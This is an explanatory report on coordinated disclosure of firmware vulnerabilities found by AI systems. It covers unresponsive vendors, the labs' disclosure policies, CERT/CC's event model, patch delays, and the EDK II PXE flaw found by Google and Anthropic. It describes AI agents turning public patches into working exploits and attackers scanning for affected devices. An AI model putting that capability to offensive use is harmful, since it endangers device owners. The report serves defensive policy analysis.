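All of this assumes that the finder can contact the vendor. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that 199 of 491 makers of consumer devices, or 40.5%, had a public way to report a flaw. The share was 9.7% in 2018 and 35.6% in 2024. Of the 68 makers new to the 2025 list, only 16 had a public way to report flaws.

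Rates vary widely by type of product. Thirteen of the 16 makers of Wi-Fi and networking equipment had a reporting channel, compared with a third of those whose main products are security devices and a quarter of lighting makers. Well-known brands are also more likely to have one. The researchers sampled popular devices at three large British retailers, and every manufacturer had a channel. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* similarly found that 28% of 75 makers of popular devices had no easily found security contact, a much smaller share than across the whole market. A lab that finds a flaw in a popular router will therefore usually have somewhere to report it, but it is more likely to have trouble with cheap cameras and smart plugs.

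For some products there is nobody to write to. Panesar and colleagues found a vehicle tracker for sale on Walmart's website with no brand name, and another device whose apparent maker sold trousers. Even an established company's reporting channel can stop working. Tefal printed the address of its disclosure policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. A reporting page doesn't guarantee a fix or permission to publish. Only 136 of the 491 makers said how quickly they would respond, and six had policies against publication.

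One of the best-known firmware flaws found by AI also involved an unresponsive vendor, XSpeeder, a Chinese company whose networking equipment is common in factories and branch offices. According to Hackread's *Critical 0day flaw Exposes 70k XSpeeder Devices as Vendor Ignores Alert*, AI agents built by the security firm pwn.ai emulated XSpeeder's devices and found a flaw that gives an outsider full control without a password. The flaw, CVE-2025-54322, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. The security firm counted about 70,000 vulnerable systems online. eSecurity Planet's *Zero-Day RCE Exposes 70,000+ XSpeeder Devices Worldwide* lists routers and smart TV controllers among the affected products.

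The firm tried for more than seven months to reach XSpeeder, got no reply, and then published the vulnerability. The flaw still received a CVE record without the vendor's help. NIST's *CVE-2025-54322* (2025) lists MITRE as the source of the record, which appeared on 27 December 2025. But owners had no fix to install. They could restrict access to the device or replace it, while attackers now knew which part of the software to examine.

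Pwn.ai chose this flaw for its first disclosure because XSpeeder, unlike other vendors, had never responded, so the case isn't typical of the firm's nearly 20 other finds. Hackread mentions no attempt to involve a coordinator. CERT/CC might not have got an answer either, but it could have warned owners months earlier and advised them on protecting their devices, without publishing the technical details.

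### The labs' rules for silence

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written policies for vendors that don't answer. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator. It still publishes at the normal deadline, which is 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. For reports sent before 2027, Anthropic waits 30 days before escalating, and the deadline is 90 days.

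Earlier escalation is an improvement, but the shorter deadline takes away much of the benefit. For a serious flaw, the coordinator would have 15 days to find the right people, wait for them to reply and contact the downstream vendors. In the dnsmasq case, 13 days passed before CERT/CC notified the big router makers, even though the maintainer was responsive. Anthropic leaves room for exceptions. When a flaw affects many projects at once, it aims to notify all of them and give every maintainer what they need to respond before publication. It also reserves the right to adjust deadlines for unusually complex fixes. Firmware that several companies have to rebuild in turn should qualify for an exception.

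OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timelines. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it when notifying the vendor, or trying to, "may be futile", for instance because the vendor may be unreachable or unresponsive. It may also share a flaw with CISA, national response teams and similar bodies without the vendor's consent, or instead of telling the vendor.

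Read literally, the futility exception lets OpenAI publish without trying to contact the vendor. OpenAI could also withhold a flaw indefinitely, since there is no date by which it must decide. Labs should be slow to call notice futile, because Tenda appeared unreachable for ten weeks and then released fixes. A rule like Anthropic's, with a date for escalation, is better because vendors can plan around it and outsiders can check whether the lab followed it.

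OpenAI's policy covers more firmware, though. It applies to both commercial and open-source software, while Anthropic's covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation to do the research. A company like XSpeeder, which never replies, is unlikely to give that authorisation. Anthropic's rule for unanswered reports therefore applies mainly to open-source maintainers, who usually reply. According to Anthropic (2026), maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of its 1,596 reports (91%) by 22 May 2026.

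A reasonable procedure for firmware would combine the two policies. The lab would report to the brand and, if it can identify them, to the contract manufacturer and the component's developer. If nobody replied within about two weeks, the lab would bring in a coordinator and give it enough time to work through the supply chain. The lab would need to choose recipients with some care, since a vendor in China, for example, has to pass reports on to the state.

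### Should the lab check every related model?

A human researcher who owns one router can't be expected to test fifty others. Building BucketLeak's collections of firmware, exploits and vendor statements took roughly 32 person-months of manual work. An AI lab can do a good part of this with far less human labor. At FirmHive's average of 2.3 hours per full search, checking the latest firmware of all 566 device models in BucketLeak would take about 1,300 hours, or 13 hours with a hundred copies of the agent running at once. Searching for one known flaw should be faster, because the agent starts with a description of the faulty code.

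The main objection to having the lab identify the affected models is that the vendor has the source code and is better placed to do it. The lab would be matching decompiled code and would make mistakes. A missed model is arguably worse than a false match if owners take its absence from the list as proof that it is safe. Some firmware isn't available for download, and Anthropic's policy would require authorisation before its agents examined another brand's closed code.

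But the BucketLeak results are a reason not to leave the search for other affected models to vendors. Netgear checked its other models in 2017 and missed five on which the exploit worked, and no vendor can check its competitors' firmware for a flaw in a shared component. A lab that has the tools and lawful access to the firmware should search related models before an advisory appears. It should then send each vendor or the coordinator a private list that separates models where an exploit worked from those where the code merely looks the same. The lab shouldn't have to guarantee that models left off the list are safe, and the search shouldn't delay the first report, since the vendor can start on a fix while the agents are still searching.

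A complete list of affected models also helps attackers. They can search for the names on a service like ZoomEye and get the internet addresses of possible targets within minutes. Without the list, they have to work out which other devices share the flaw. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*, Hui Jun Tay compared this to watching a lock-picking video and recognising the lock on a gate down the street.

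Leaving a vulnerable model off the published list protects its owner less than it used to, because attackers can download the same firmware and use similar agents to find the flaw. Most owners can't check their own routers and depend on the list, so the omission mainly keeps them from learning that they're at risk. Tay and colleagues defended publishing their results partly by arguing that the exploits were already public. A lab that has found a new flaw can't make that argument, so it should keep the list private during the embargo. When the advisory comes out, it should name every model known to be vulnerable, including those without a fix, and leave out the working exploit.

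## When is a firmware flaw fixed, and should publication wait for that?

An advisory that names every vulnerable model also has to state which of them are fixed. People use "fixed" or "patched" for four different events:

1. A developer corrects the source code.
2. The vendor releases firmware with the correction for a particular model.
3. An owner installs that firmware on a device.
4. Most of the devices in use are running it.

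In the Larkfield case, the first event is the volunteer's correction to his web server, which by itself protects no router. The second must happen separately for every model of every brand that uses the web server, and for some models it never will. The third happens one household at a time. Nobody announces the fourth, and usually only a vendor whose devices report their version could know about it. A lab that promises to wait for "the patch" could mean any of these four events, which can be months apart.

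Public records seldom show when a fix was released or installed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) collected dated evidence on 3,758 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. It found disclosure dates for 98% of them but fix dates for only 15.7%. Of those 590 fix dates, 532 came from Red Hat and Microsoft, so they are a poor guide to routers or cameras. A CVE record can list the fixed version, but it has no structured field for the day the vendor released it. Each device's owner holds the date the fix was installed.

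### How long each step takes

Some of the best recent measurements come from phones, whose firmware contains the Linux kernel, as router firmware often does. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) followed 17 kernel flaws from the public Linux fix to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. Fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Android's own kernel branches, counting only branches that had received them, and at least 71.4 days counting those still waiting. They took a median of 181 days to reach the phones' firmware, but that figure rests on only eight pairs of flaw and phone and leaves out flaws that Google had not yet fixed. Google released 64.1% of the Pixel firmware images with at least one of the 17 flaws still in them after that flaw's CVE record was public.

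Google develops Android and sells the Pixel, so its firmware supply chain is among the shortest. A router brand may have to wait for a chip maker and a contract manufacturer before it can release a fix, and some vendors never adopt the fix. *AutoFirm* (2024) compared successive firmware releases for the same series of devices and found that outdated or vulnerable libraries persisted in 67.3% of cases. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2022) found that third-party components in firmware were five years out of date on average.

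Testing accounts for much of the delay even when the vendor is willing. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a network card that a large data-centre operator designed for its own servers. The operator's engineers took two weeks to reproduce a memory-corruption fault, one week to correct the firmware and two weeks to test it. Firmware faults in cards from outside vendors typically took about five months to resolve, and one took 52 weeks. Even the fastest of those fixes needed 7 to 10 weeks of testing by the vendor, the manufacturer and the operator.

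The same operator also found that when it updated firmware only during routine maintenance, it took more than 60 days to cover 90% of its machines and more than 120 to reach the last ones. A system that targeted the machines needing an update cut the rollout to under four weeks. Few device owners have that much control over their equipment.

Households depend on the vendor to update the device automatically. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) reviews research on ordinary software that suggests how much this matters. Frei and colleagues found that automatic updates are the main influence on how fast users patch, and Sarabi and colleagues found that the vendor's speed matters more than the users' promptness. Without automatic updates, even professionals can be slow to patch. Two weeks after serious flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, were disclosed in 2002, more than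 two thirds of the affected servers that Rescorla tested were still vulnerable.

Fraunhofer ISI's *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors* puts the age of installed firmware on connected devices at 299 days in Singapore, 477 in Malaysia and 716 in Japan. A device can be out of date because its owner ignored an update or because the vendor never released one, and these figures combine both delays. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) records three devices using versions of cURL, a common program for transferring data, that were more than 90 releases behind and about 12 years old. Comparable figures for home routers are hard to find.

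### Factories and abandoned products

Industrial controllers are slower to receive fixes, partly because updating one usually means stopping the pumps, valves or production line it runs. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) describes the planning, downtime and testing that each change requires. (OT, or operational technology, is equipment that controls physical processes.) Many plants also run a configuration that the vendor has certified, so they need the vendor's approval before they change it. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) lists vendor revalidation among the causes of delay, along with the need for continuous operation and a lack of suitable update tools. If the controller is part of a safety system, the owner may also have to repeat some of the safety assessment. A plant may therefore leave finished firmware uninstalled until its next planned shutdown,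 which can be a year away.

Published evidence on controllers shows more clearly that they are out of date than how long updates are delayed. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) reports an internet scan that found many Rockwell Automation MicroLogix 1400 controllers. Every "Type A" unit in the scan appeared to have a flaw that lets an outsider run code on it. Rockwell had published an advisory about that flaw, but it was still offering customers a different firmware version with a known vulnerability, apparently without a warning.

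For end-of-life devices, the second event never happens. *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes taking full control of two such products from the local network, a Netgear router and the Bitdefender Box, a device for protecting home networks. Bitdefender discontinued the Box in July 2021, and its update servers were offline by the time Trail of Bits examined it. The Box accepted only firmware with Bitdefender's digital signature, but it did not check whether the version was newer than the one installed. An attacker could therefore undo an installed fix by installing an older, genuine version that still had the flaw.

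Vendors can also fix a flaw in supported models but leave it in abandoned ones. In 2020 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, refused Netgear a second extension and published a flaw in its routers before there was a fix. Security Affairs, a news site, reported that Netgear would fix only some of the affected routers because others had reached end of life. Owners may not know whether their router is still supported. "People might not even be aware that it's expired," Hui Jun Tay told Arizona State University.

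### A model of the order of events

Whether a disclosure goes well depends partly on the order in which things happen. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, turned this into a model for measuring how well coordinated disclosure works, which CERT/CC has since built into its documentation. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines six events:

- **V**, vendor aware: the vendor knows of the flaw, however it found out.
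- **F**, fix ready: the vendor has a fix that owners could install, whether or not it has released it.
- **D**, fix deployed: the fix is installed.
- **P**, public aware: the flaw is publicly known, for instance from an advisory or because someone compared two firmware versions.
- **X**, exploit public: someone has published the method of attack in enough detail for others to repeat it.
- **A**, attacks observed: there is evidence that someone has used the flaw.

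CERT/CC's *Case State Model Definition* tracks six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit is published, and an attack is observed. The first three can only happen in that order, so they allow four combinations. Each of the other three may or may not have happened, which allows eight, so the model has 4 × 8 = 32 states. It writes each state with capital letters for events that have happened and lowercase letters for those that haven't. For example, VFdPxa means that a fix is ready and the public knows of the flaw, but nobody has installed the fix, published an exploit or observed an attack.

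A history is one complete ordering of the six events. There are 720 ways to order six things. The rule that V comes before F and F before D leaves a sixth of them, or 120. Two further rules in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* reduce these to 70. If the public learns of the flaw before the vendor does, the vendor must learn of it next. If someone publishes an exploit before the public knows of the flaw, the public must learn of it next. The count can be checked by adding up the four possible cases:

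| How the flaw becomes known | Histories |
|---|---|
| Vendor knows before the public, and the public knows before an exploit is published | 36 |
| Vendor knows first, and a published exploit then alerts the public | 15 |
| Public knows first, the vendor learns next, and an exploit is published later | 15 |
| A published exploit alerts the public, and the vendor learns next | 4 |
| Total | 70 |

CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* gives 12 preferences for the order of events. Nine are that V, F and D should each come before P, X and A. The other three are that the public should know before an exploit is published, that the public should know before attacks begin, and that an exploit should be published before attacks begin. CERT/CC argues for the last one on the grounds that attackers have a greater advantage when only they have the exploit.

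Only one history, V-F-D-P-X-A, meets all 12. If every permitted next event were equally likely, that history would occur once in 384 cases, and the worst history, A-X-P-V-F-D, would occur once in 12. People who coordinate disclosures can compare their results with these frequencies to tell whether they are doing better than chance.

### A router and a pump controller in the model

Suppose the Larkfield R2 updates itself. The researcher reports the flaw (V), and Larkfield builds new firmware (F), sends it to the routers (D) and then publishes the advisory (P). If an exploit and attacks follow, the history meets all 12 preferences. If Larkfield instead publishes the advisory on the day it releases the firmware, the history misses only one preference, because the public learns of the flaw before the routers are updated.

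Suppose the same web server is in a pump controller at a water plant. Its vendor can publish firmware but cannot install it, and CERT/CC notes that vendors in this position get no further than "fix ready". The plant waits for its yearly shutdown to install the update. Meanwhile, the advisory appears, someone publishes an exploit and attacks begin.

| Case | Order | Preferences met, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
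| Router updates itself before the advisory | V-F-D-P-X-A | 12 |
| Router updates itself after the advisory | V-F-P-D-X-A | 11 |
| Controller, exploit published before the shutdown | V-F-P-X-A-D | 9 |
| Controller, attackers build their own exploit before the shutdown | V-F-P-A-D-X | 9 |
| Another router maker first learns of the flaw from the public fix to the web server | P-V-X-A-F-D | 5 |

The two controller cases get the same score. In the second, the finder withheld the exploit until after the shutdown, but attackers worked it out for themselves. Withholding it would probably still reduce the number of attackers, but the score can't reflect this because it weights each preference equally and ignores the number of attacks.

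The last row shows the usual danger with shared components. The maintainer has a fix, so for him the flaw is at F, but the other router maker has not started. CERT/CC therefore tracks the state separately for each vendor. "Fix deployed" raises a similar problem, because it is easy to tell when one device is up to date but much harder to tell when a million are.

Some of the model's assumptions also fit firmware poorly. Every history contains all six events, so an end-of-life router that never gets a fix has no history and stays at Vfd. The model assumes that vendors know at least as much as the public. That is doubtful for companies like XSpeeder, which apparently never read its mail. The model covers the order of events but not their timing, so it treats a one-day gap between fix and installation the same as a one-year gap. If an attacker builds an exploit and keeps it private, the model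 records no event until someone observes an attack. That omission was reasonable when building an exploit took a specialist weeks, but it matters more now that an agent can do it in hours.

### Rules that wait for a fix

From 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it published, on top of the vendor's time to produce the fix. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team had dropped the extra time. It now publishes a set number of days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, though it will still track fixes.

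Her main argument is that attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so waiting after the patch creates "a false sense of secrecy". She also points to the workload. Agreeing with a vendor on whether a flaw was fixed often took several exchanges for one report, and Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Some vendors also respond by temporarily switching off the affected code instead of correcting it, so it may be unclear whether the flaw is fixed.

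The workload argument is even stronger for firmware, because a lab would have to settle the question for every model of every brand that uses the faulty code. But Silvanovich allows rare exceptions. Project Zero made them for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws, and will continue to make them.

For reports sent from 2027, Anthropic aims to share a flaw with defenders when a patch is released, or at its deadline if that comes first, but it still generally withholds the full technical details until 30 days after the patch. It may publish them sooner if they are already known or would help defenders against ongoing attacks. It may wait longer if the patch is unusually complex to install or the flaw affects an unusually large number of systems. Many serious firmware flaws would meet one of those conditions, so a lab that followed this rule would often have to decide case by case.

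The rule also does not define when a patch counts as available. If the 30 days began when the volunteer corrected his web server, they could run out before Larkfield had released any firmware. The 30 days should instead start when the vendor releases the patched firmware for a given model. Even then, models would have different dates but share the same technical details. A lab would have to choose between counting from the first release and counting from the last, and if it chose the last, the slowest vendor would determine when the details were published.

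### What the patch gives away

*Aftershock* directly tests Silvanovich's main argument. Shehada and Qian gave agents public Linux patches, with the code change and the developers' description, but no example of an attack. The agents first tried to trigger each flaw from an ordinary app on a virtual Android phone, then to turn it into an attack that takes full control of the phone. They had no web search, so they couldn't copy an existing exploit. The researchers tested every finished attack on a fresh copy of the virtual phone with its normal protections on.

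Of 152 candidate flaws, the agents triggered 38 and exploited 17. A successful case took a median of 14.3 hours and cost $321. When the researchers moved exploits to real Pixel phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded. Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach those phones. Together, these results are strong evidence that attackers no longer need the finder's write-up. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study, so defenders who relied on the bulletins would have missed most of them.

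But the agents exploited fewer than half of the flaws they could trigger, and a detailed write-up might have helped with some of the others. Linux patches are also unusually easy to study because the source code is public. A router vendor usually publishes only a new binary, which an attacker has to compare with the old one to find the change. That is more difficult, but it is not a reliable barrier, because Claroty's agent produced its findings on the Zenitel intercom in minutes without any patch to compare.

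Details still make attacks easier, and a finished exploit makes them easier again. In the Netgear case of 2020, a researcher published an exploit that automatically identified the router's model and firmware version. Someone with no firmware skills could use such a tool against thousands of routers, including those that Netgear had decided not to fix. This is the best argument for holding details back, and it still applies after 30 days because the unfixed routers remain vulnerable for as long as people use them.

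A waiting period helps only devices that get the fix before it ends. A 30-day wait may cover most of the patch gap for a router that updates itself, but it makes little difference for a controller that is patched only during a yearly shutdown. A lab that waited for end-of-life devices to be safe would never publish anything about them.

A fix for one model can also expose related ones. Anyone who compares the fixed model's old and new firmware can find the flaw and look for it in models that never got the fix, such as the 14 Netgear models left with CVE-2017-6334. A silent fix, which a vendor releases without mentioning the flaw, also exposes devices that haven't been updated, because attackers can study the new firmware while owners see no reason to install it.

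The advisory should come out with the first firmware release, or at the lab's deadline if that comes first, without waiting for owners to install anything, because most owners can't act until they know about the flaw. The technical details can follow later if a short wait would let many devices update themselves. If a large number of the affected devices will never get a fix, the lab should never publish the working exploit. Withholding it will make it harder for other researchers to check whether the vendor's fix is complete, so the lab should offer it privately to coordinators and to people who test the affected equipment.

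Keeping a flaw secret no longer protects anyone once someone publishes an exploit. CERT/CC says attacks are likely to succeed when a fix is ready but not installed and an exploit is public, a state it labels VFdPXa, and that any remaining embargo should end at that point.

### Protection without a patch

An advisory is more useful if it explains what owners can do when they can't install a fix. The simplest option is to turn off the vulnerable feature. Trail of Bits attacked the Netgear router through UPnP, a service that lets devices on a home network configure the router automatically. Many households could do without UPnP. But turning off a feature works only if the device has a setting for it and the setting actually stops the service.

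A plant can use network filtering to keep attackers from reaching the flaw, by putting its controllers on a separate network and allowing connections only from the few computers that need them. This is much harder for a home router, which usually has no device in front of it to do the filtering. Filtering at the internet connection also wouldn't stop an attack on the Larkfield R2, because that attack comes from inside the home network. So although the controller takes longer to patch than the router, it is easier to protect, as long as the plant hasn't left it open to the internet.

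Detection rules let monitoring equipment recognise an attempted attack and alert the owner or block the traffic, but they don't fix the flaw. Writing a rule requires knowing what the attack looks like on the network, so technical details are useful to defenders too. A published rule also reveals part of the attack method, which is a reason for a lab to give the rule to security companies and internet providers before publishing the full details.

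Advisories often leave all of this out. Huff and colleagues reviewed nearly 1,400 entries in CISA's list of exploited flaws and found that only 13.4% included specific steps an owner could take instead of patching. Another 5% had advice too general to use. Most of the entries were for ordinary software that plants also use, such as Windows. Only two were for industrial control software, so the figure for controller firmware could be quite different.

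To fill the gap, the researchers matched published descriptions of flaws and exploits to a standard catalogue of attack methods, then adapted its recommended defences to industrial sites. This produced 252 measures for 198 vulnerabilities, with network segmentation the most common. The researchers rated how well the measures should work but didn't test them on plant equipment. A lab that has already built a working attack is better placed to test a workaround, because it can apply the workaround to its own test device and run the attack again before the advisory goes out.

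Vendors can prepare as well. Project Zero's *How to fix a bug in a fix* (2026) describes emergency systems that let some large vendors deal with a small number of flaws much faster than their normal updates do. A small router maker is unlikely to have such a system and probably can't build one during a 30-day embargo.

When a vendor has abandoned a product, its owner can sometimes install community firmware, as Trail of Bits suggests. But open-source firmware often lacks automatic updates and protection against reinstalling old versions, according to *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025). It is therefore a reasonable choice only for someone willing to maintain it, not for a household that has never opened the administration page. If an end-of-life router has no tested workaround, the advisory should tell owners plainly to replace it.

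## What happened when two labs found the same firmware flaw?

In 2026, AI systems at Google and Anthropic separately found the same critical flaw in the code that most servers run when they start up. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, was meant to stay secret until January 2027, but it became public in October, about three weeks before the server maker HPE had a firmware fix.

The flaw is in EDK II, an open-source project run by the TianoCore community. Most hardware makers use EDK II to build their UEFI firmware, which runs first when a computer switches on, prepares the hardware and starts the operating system. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, lists the firmware suppliers AMI, Insyde and Phoenix among the companies that build on EDK II, along with Microsoft, whose version is called Project Mu.

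### An old mistake in code without a maintainer

Servers can use a feature called PXE to load their operating system over the network instead of from their own disk. Companies use it to set up or reinstall many machines at once. During a PXE startup, EDK II's code stores network error messages in a fixed-size buffer but miscalculates the length, so an oversized message overflows the buffer.

An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine during the short time it is booting from the network. The attack will at least crash the machine and stop it from starting. An attacker who also knows which firmware build the machine runs can take control before the operating system loads. Kershaw points out that UEFI firmware at this stage has none of the protections that operating systems use to limit the damage from overflows. He also relays security researcher HD Moore's warning that someone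 with brief network access could use the flaw to break disk encryption.

The flaw dates from April 2008. Early reports gave its age as 16 years, counting from November 2010, when developers carried the faulty code into the part of EDK II that handles IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers revised the code four times, security auditors reviewed it, and fuzzing projects tested it without finding the flaw.

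People had good reason to look closely at this code. *PixieFail*, by the French security company Quarkslab, describes nine other flaws in the same package, NetworkPkg, found after only a "cursory inspection". When those flaws became public in January 2024, NetworkPkg had lacked a designated maintainer for about six months. It still had none in February 2026, when TianoCore ranked it the most urgent of its unmaintained packages.

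### What each lab contributed

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). The team used a review pipeline built on Google's Gemini models. Before an engineer sees the report, the pipeline cross-checks suspected flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

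The team then built a proof of concept to find out how much damage the flaw could do. Their code took over a test machine without crashing it and disabled the firmware's signature checks. The machine then started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent that, was still switched on. This is much stronger evidence of severity than a crash, though the team was attacking its own machine and could learn which firmware build it ran.

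Anthropic found the flaw in early September with an unreleased research model. The model worked only from the code, without crash reports or testing tools to help locate the error. It also wrote a fix, unit tests (short programs that check one piece of code), backports (versions of the fix for older releases) and detection rules. Anthropic's researchers verified this work before the fix went to TianoCore's maintainers.

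The two contributions overlapped less than duplicate reports usually do. Google showed what an attacker could achieve, and Anthropic did much of the work a package's maintainer would normally do. The backports were probably especially useful, because firmware vendors often build on old copies of open-source code. A second report that only described the overflow again would mostly have added to TianoCore's review work.

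The Hacker News describes the discoveries as independent, and the labs did use different models and tools. But both labs may have chosen NetworkPkg because it had a record of serious flaws and was publicly known to lack a maintainer. Two labs are more likely to find the same flaw there than in the firmware of an obscure camera. The case shows that labs can find the same flaw within about four months of each other, but it is poor evidence of how often they will.

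### How the embargo ended

AMI ended the secrecy by posting the fix in a public pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read. TianoCore merged the fix into EDK II on 15 October and published its advisory on 22 October. It rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0.

AMI had a legitimate reason to know about the flaw, and a pull request is the ordinary way to submit code to an open-source project, so an embargo can fail without anyone intending to leak anything. TianoCore had handled earlier fixes to the same package more carefully. When the developer Doug Flick submitted the PixieFail patches, Flick noted in *Security Patches for EDK II Network Stack* that they had already been reviewed under a GitHub security advisory, which a project can keep private while it works on a fix.

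In October, the fix was public for at least a week before the advisory, which was bad for server owners. During that time, anyone who understood the change could have worked out the flaw and built an attack, as the agents in *Aftershock* did from some public Linux patches. Most server owners had no reason to read EDK II's pull requests.

As soon as it noticed the pull request, TianoCore could have published a short advisory with steps owners could take without new firmware. Once the fix was public, each day without that advice helped attackers more than owners. Owners whose machines start from their own disks could have switched off network booting. Those who depend on network booting could have moved it to an isolated network and filtered out oversized error messages.

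The advisory was easy to misread. The faulty code was in every EDK II release from 2008 until the fix, but the advisory identified the affected software as EDK II's main development code as of 14 September 2026. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) therefore concluded that the flaw could expose "systems running a specific development build". Server owners also have no easy way to tell which version of EDK II a particular HPE or Supermicro machine uses, so the advisory was useful mainly to firmware developers.

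Other embargoes failed that month. Kershaw reports that a PHP flaw leaked a day early and that someone sent a batch of Linux kernel flaws to the public mailing list instead of the private one. He notes that confidentiality labels have no legal force and work only because everyone agrees to respect them. That is weak protection for a secret shared among firmware suppliers, server makers, cloud companies and Linux distributors.

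But long firmware embargoes don't always fail. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024) shows that AMI received notice of the PixieFail flaws on 3 August 2023, 166 days before CERT/CC published them. AMI therefore took part in both cases, and the January 2027 date wasn't unusually cautious for UEFI firmware.

### Fixed code, unfixed servers

By the time the labs published their own accounts, the code had been fixed for more than a month. Google's technical analysis, which calls the flaw PXEcute, came out in the last full week of November. It was followed on 30 November by Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), which warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) gives the position on 2 December:

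| Supplier | Status of the fix |
|---|---|
| HPE | Available for ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12 servers and several other product lines, in builds dated 11 to 13 November |
| Supermicro | Available for individual models, but only "by request" for many older boards |
| Microsoft Project Mu | In the release branches since 26 October |
| AMD | Refers customers to the maker of their hardware |
| Amazon Linux | AL2 fixed on 30 October; AL2023 not affected |
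| Debian and Ubuntu | No fix yet in Debian's stable releases; Ubuntu still has to evaluate the flaw |

The Linux entries concern virtual machines, simulated computers that also need firmware to start. Linux distributors supply EDK II for this purpose as an ordinary software package. Updating the package fixes the virtual machines but not the physical server they run on. An administrator who sees CVE-2026-97631 marked as fixed after a Linux update could easily assume the whole machine is safe.

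HPE's builds are dated four weeks after TianoCore merged the fix. That is fast for server firmware, although HPE may have started work during the embargo. ThreatRoundup reports Anthropic's estimate that critical UEFI fixes take 6 to 12 months or more to reach machines in use. If that period is counted from the merge, many servers would remain vulnerable until at least April 2027, and some until after October 2027. Moore expects the flaw to remain indefinitely in servers whose makers no longer support them.

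By 2 December, nobody had reported an attack, and the flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. One statistical model put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at 1.7%, higher than for about 78% of CVEs but low for a flaw with a severity score of 9.5. The severity score reflects what an attacker could do to a machine booting from the network. According to Red Hat, attackers can't use the flaw this way against machines that are already running or that start from a local disk.

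Six weeks without a known attack is reassuring but weak evidence that none has happened, because security software that runs inside the operating system may not notice code that took control before the operating system started. Three public code repositories reportedly contain exploits for the flaw. Some may be fake, since criminals often publish fake exploits to infect the researchers who download them. If even one works, CERT/CC would consider attacks likely to succeed against a server where the fix has not been installed.

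### What a 30-day deadline would have changed

The table shows how this case would run under Anthropic's current 90-day deadline and under the 30-day deadline that replaces it for critical flaws in 2027. It assumes that each lab reported the flaw as soon as it found it and made no exception to the deadline.

| Start of the clock | Publication after 30 days | Publication after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
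| Google's find, May 2026 | June | August |
| Anthropic's find, early September 2026 | Early October | Early December |

All four dates are earlier than January 2027, so the planned embargo would have needed an exception under either deadline. AMI's pull request brought the advisory forward to within about three weeks of the date a 30-day deadline would have set for Anthropic's report, which makes the case a rough, accidental trial of early publication.

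Publication in early October would have left owners of HPE servers waiting about five weeks for firmware instead of three, but they would have learned earlier that they could switch off network booting. For most owners, earlier publication would probably have been better, because a workaround that takes minutes would protect them more than keeping secret a flaw that several companies already knew about. The case for it is weaker for a data centre that reinstalls machines over the network every day and can't easily isolate that traffic.

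Publication in June would have been riskier. NetworkPkg had no maintainer to write a fix, and TianoCore didn't merge one until about five months after Google discovered the flaw. That was only five or six weeks after Anthropic discovered it, which suggests that a patch with tests and backports can speed up a merge. But AMI's pull request may also have sped it up, and the dates aren't enough to separate the two effects. A lab that wants to hold an unmaintained project to a 30-day deadline should at least send a tested patch with its report.

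Waiting until January would have given server makers about ten more weeks to build firmware before attackers could study the fix. That would have helped owners who install updates promptly, but January would still have come well before most servers were likely to have the fix, if Anthropic's estimate is right. Other vendors might not have been ready even by then. In another UEFI case, AMI and Cisco both received notice on 8 April 2026, according to a CERT/CC notice by Sarvepalli (2026). AMI confirmed the next day that it was affected, but Cisco's statement is dated 7 September, and Cisco had a variation of the flaw that needed its own CVE identifier.

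ThreatRoundup reports that EDK II's maintainers now argue that keeping such flaws secret has little point when someone else's AI can find them again cheaply. This case partly supports them, because Anthropic's model found the flaw while Google's discovery was still secret, and an attacker could have done the same. But nobody outside Anthropic had that model, so its success doesn't prove that an ordinary criminal group could have found the flaw in September. A short embargo can still be useful if vendors use the time to build patched firmware.

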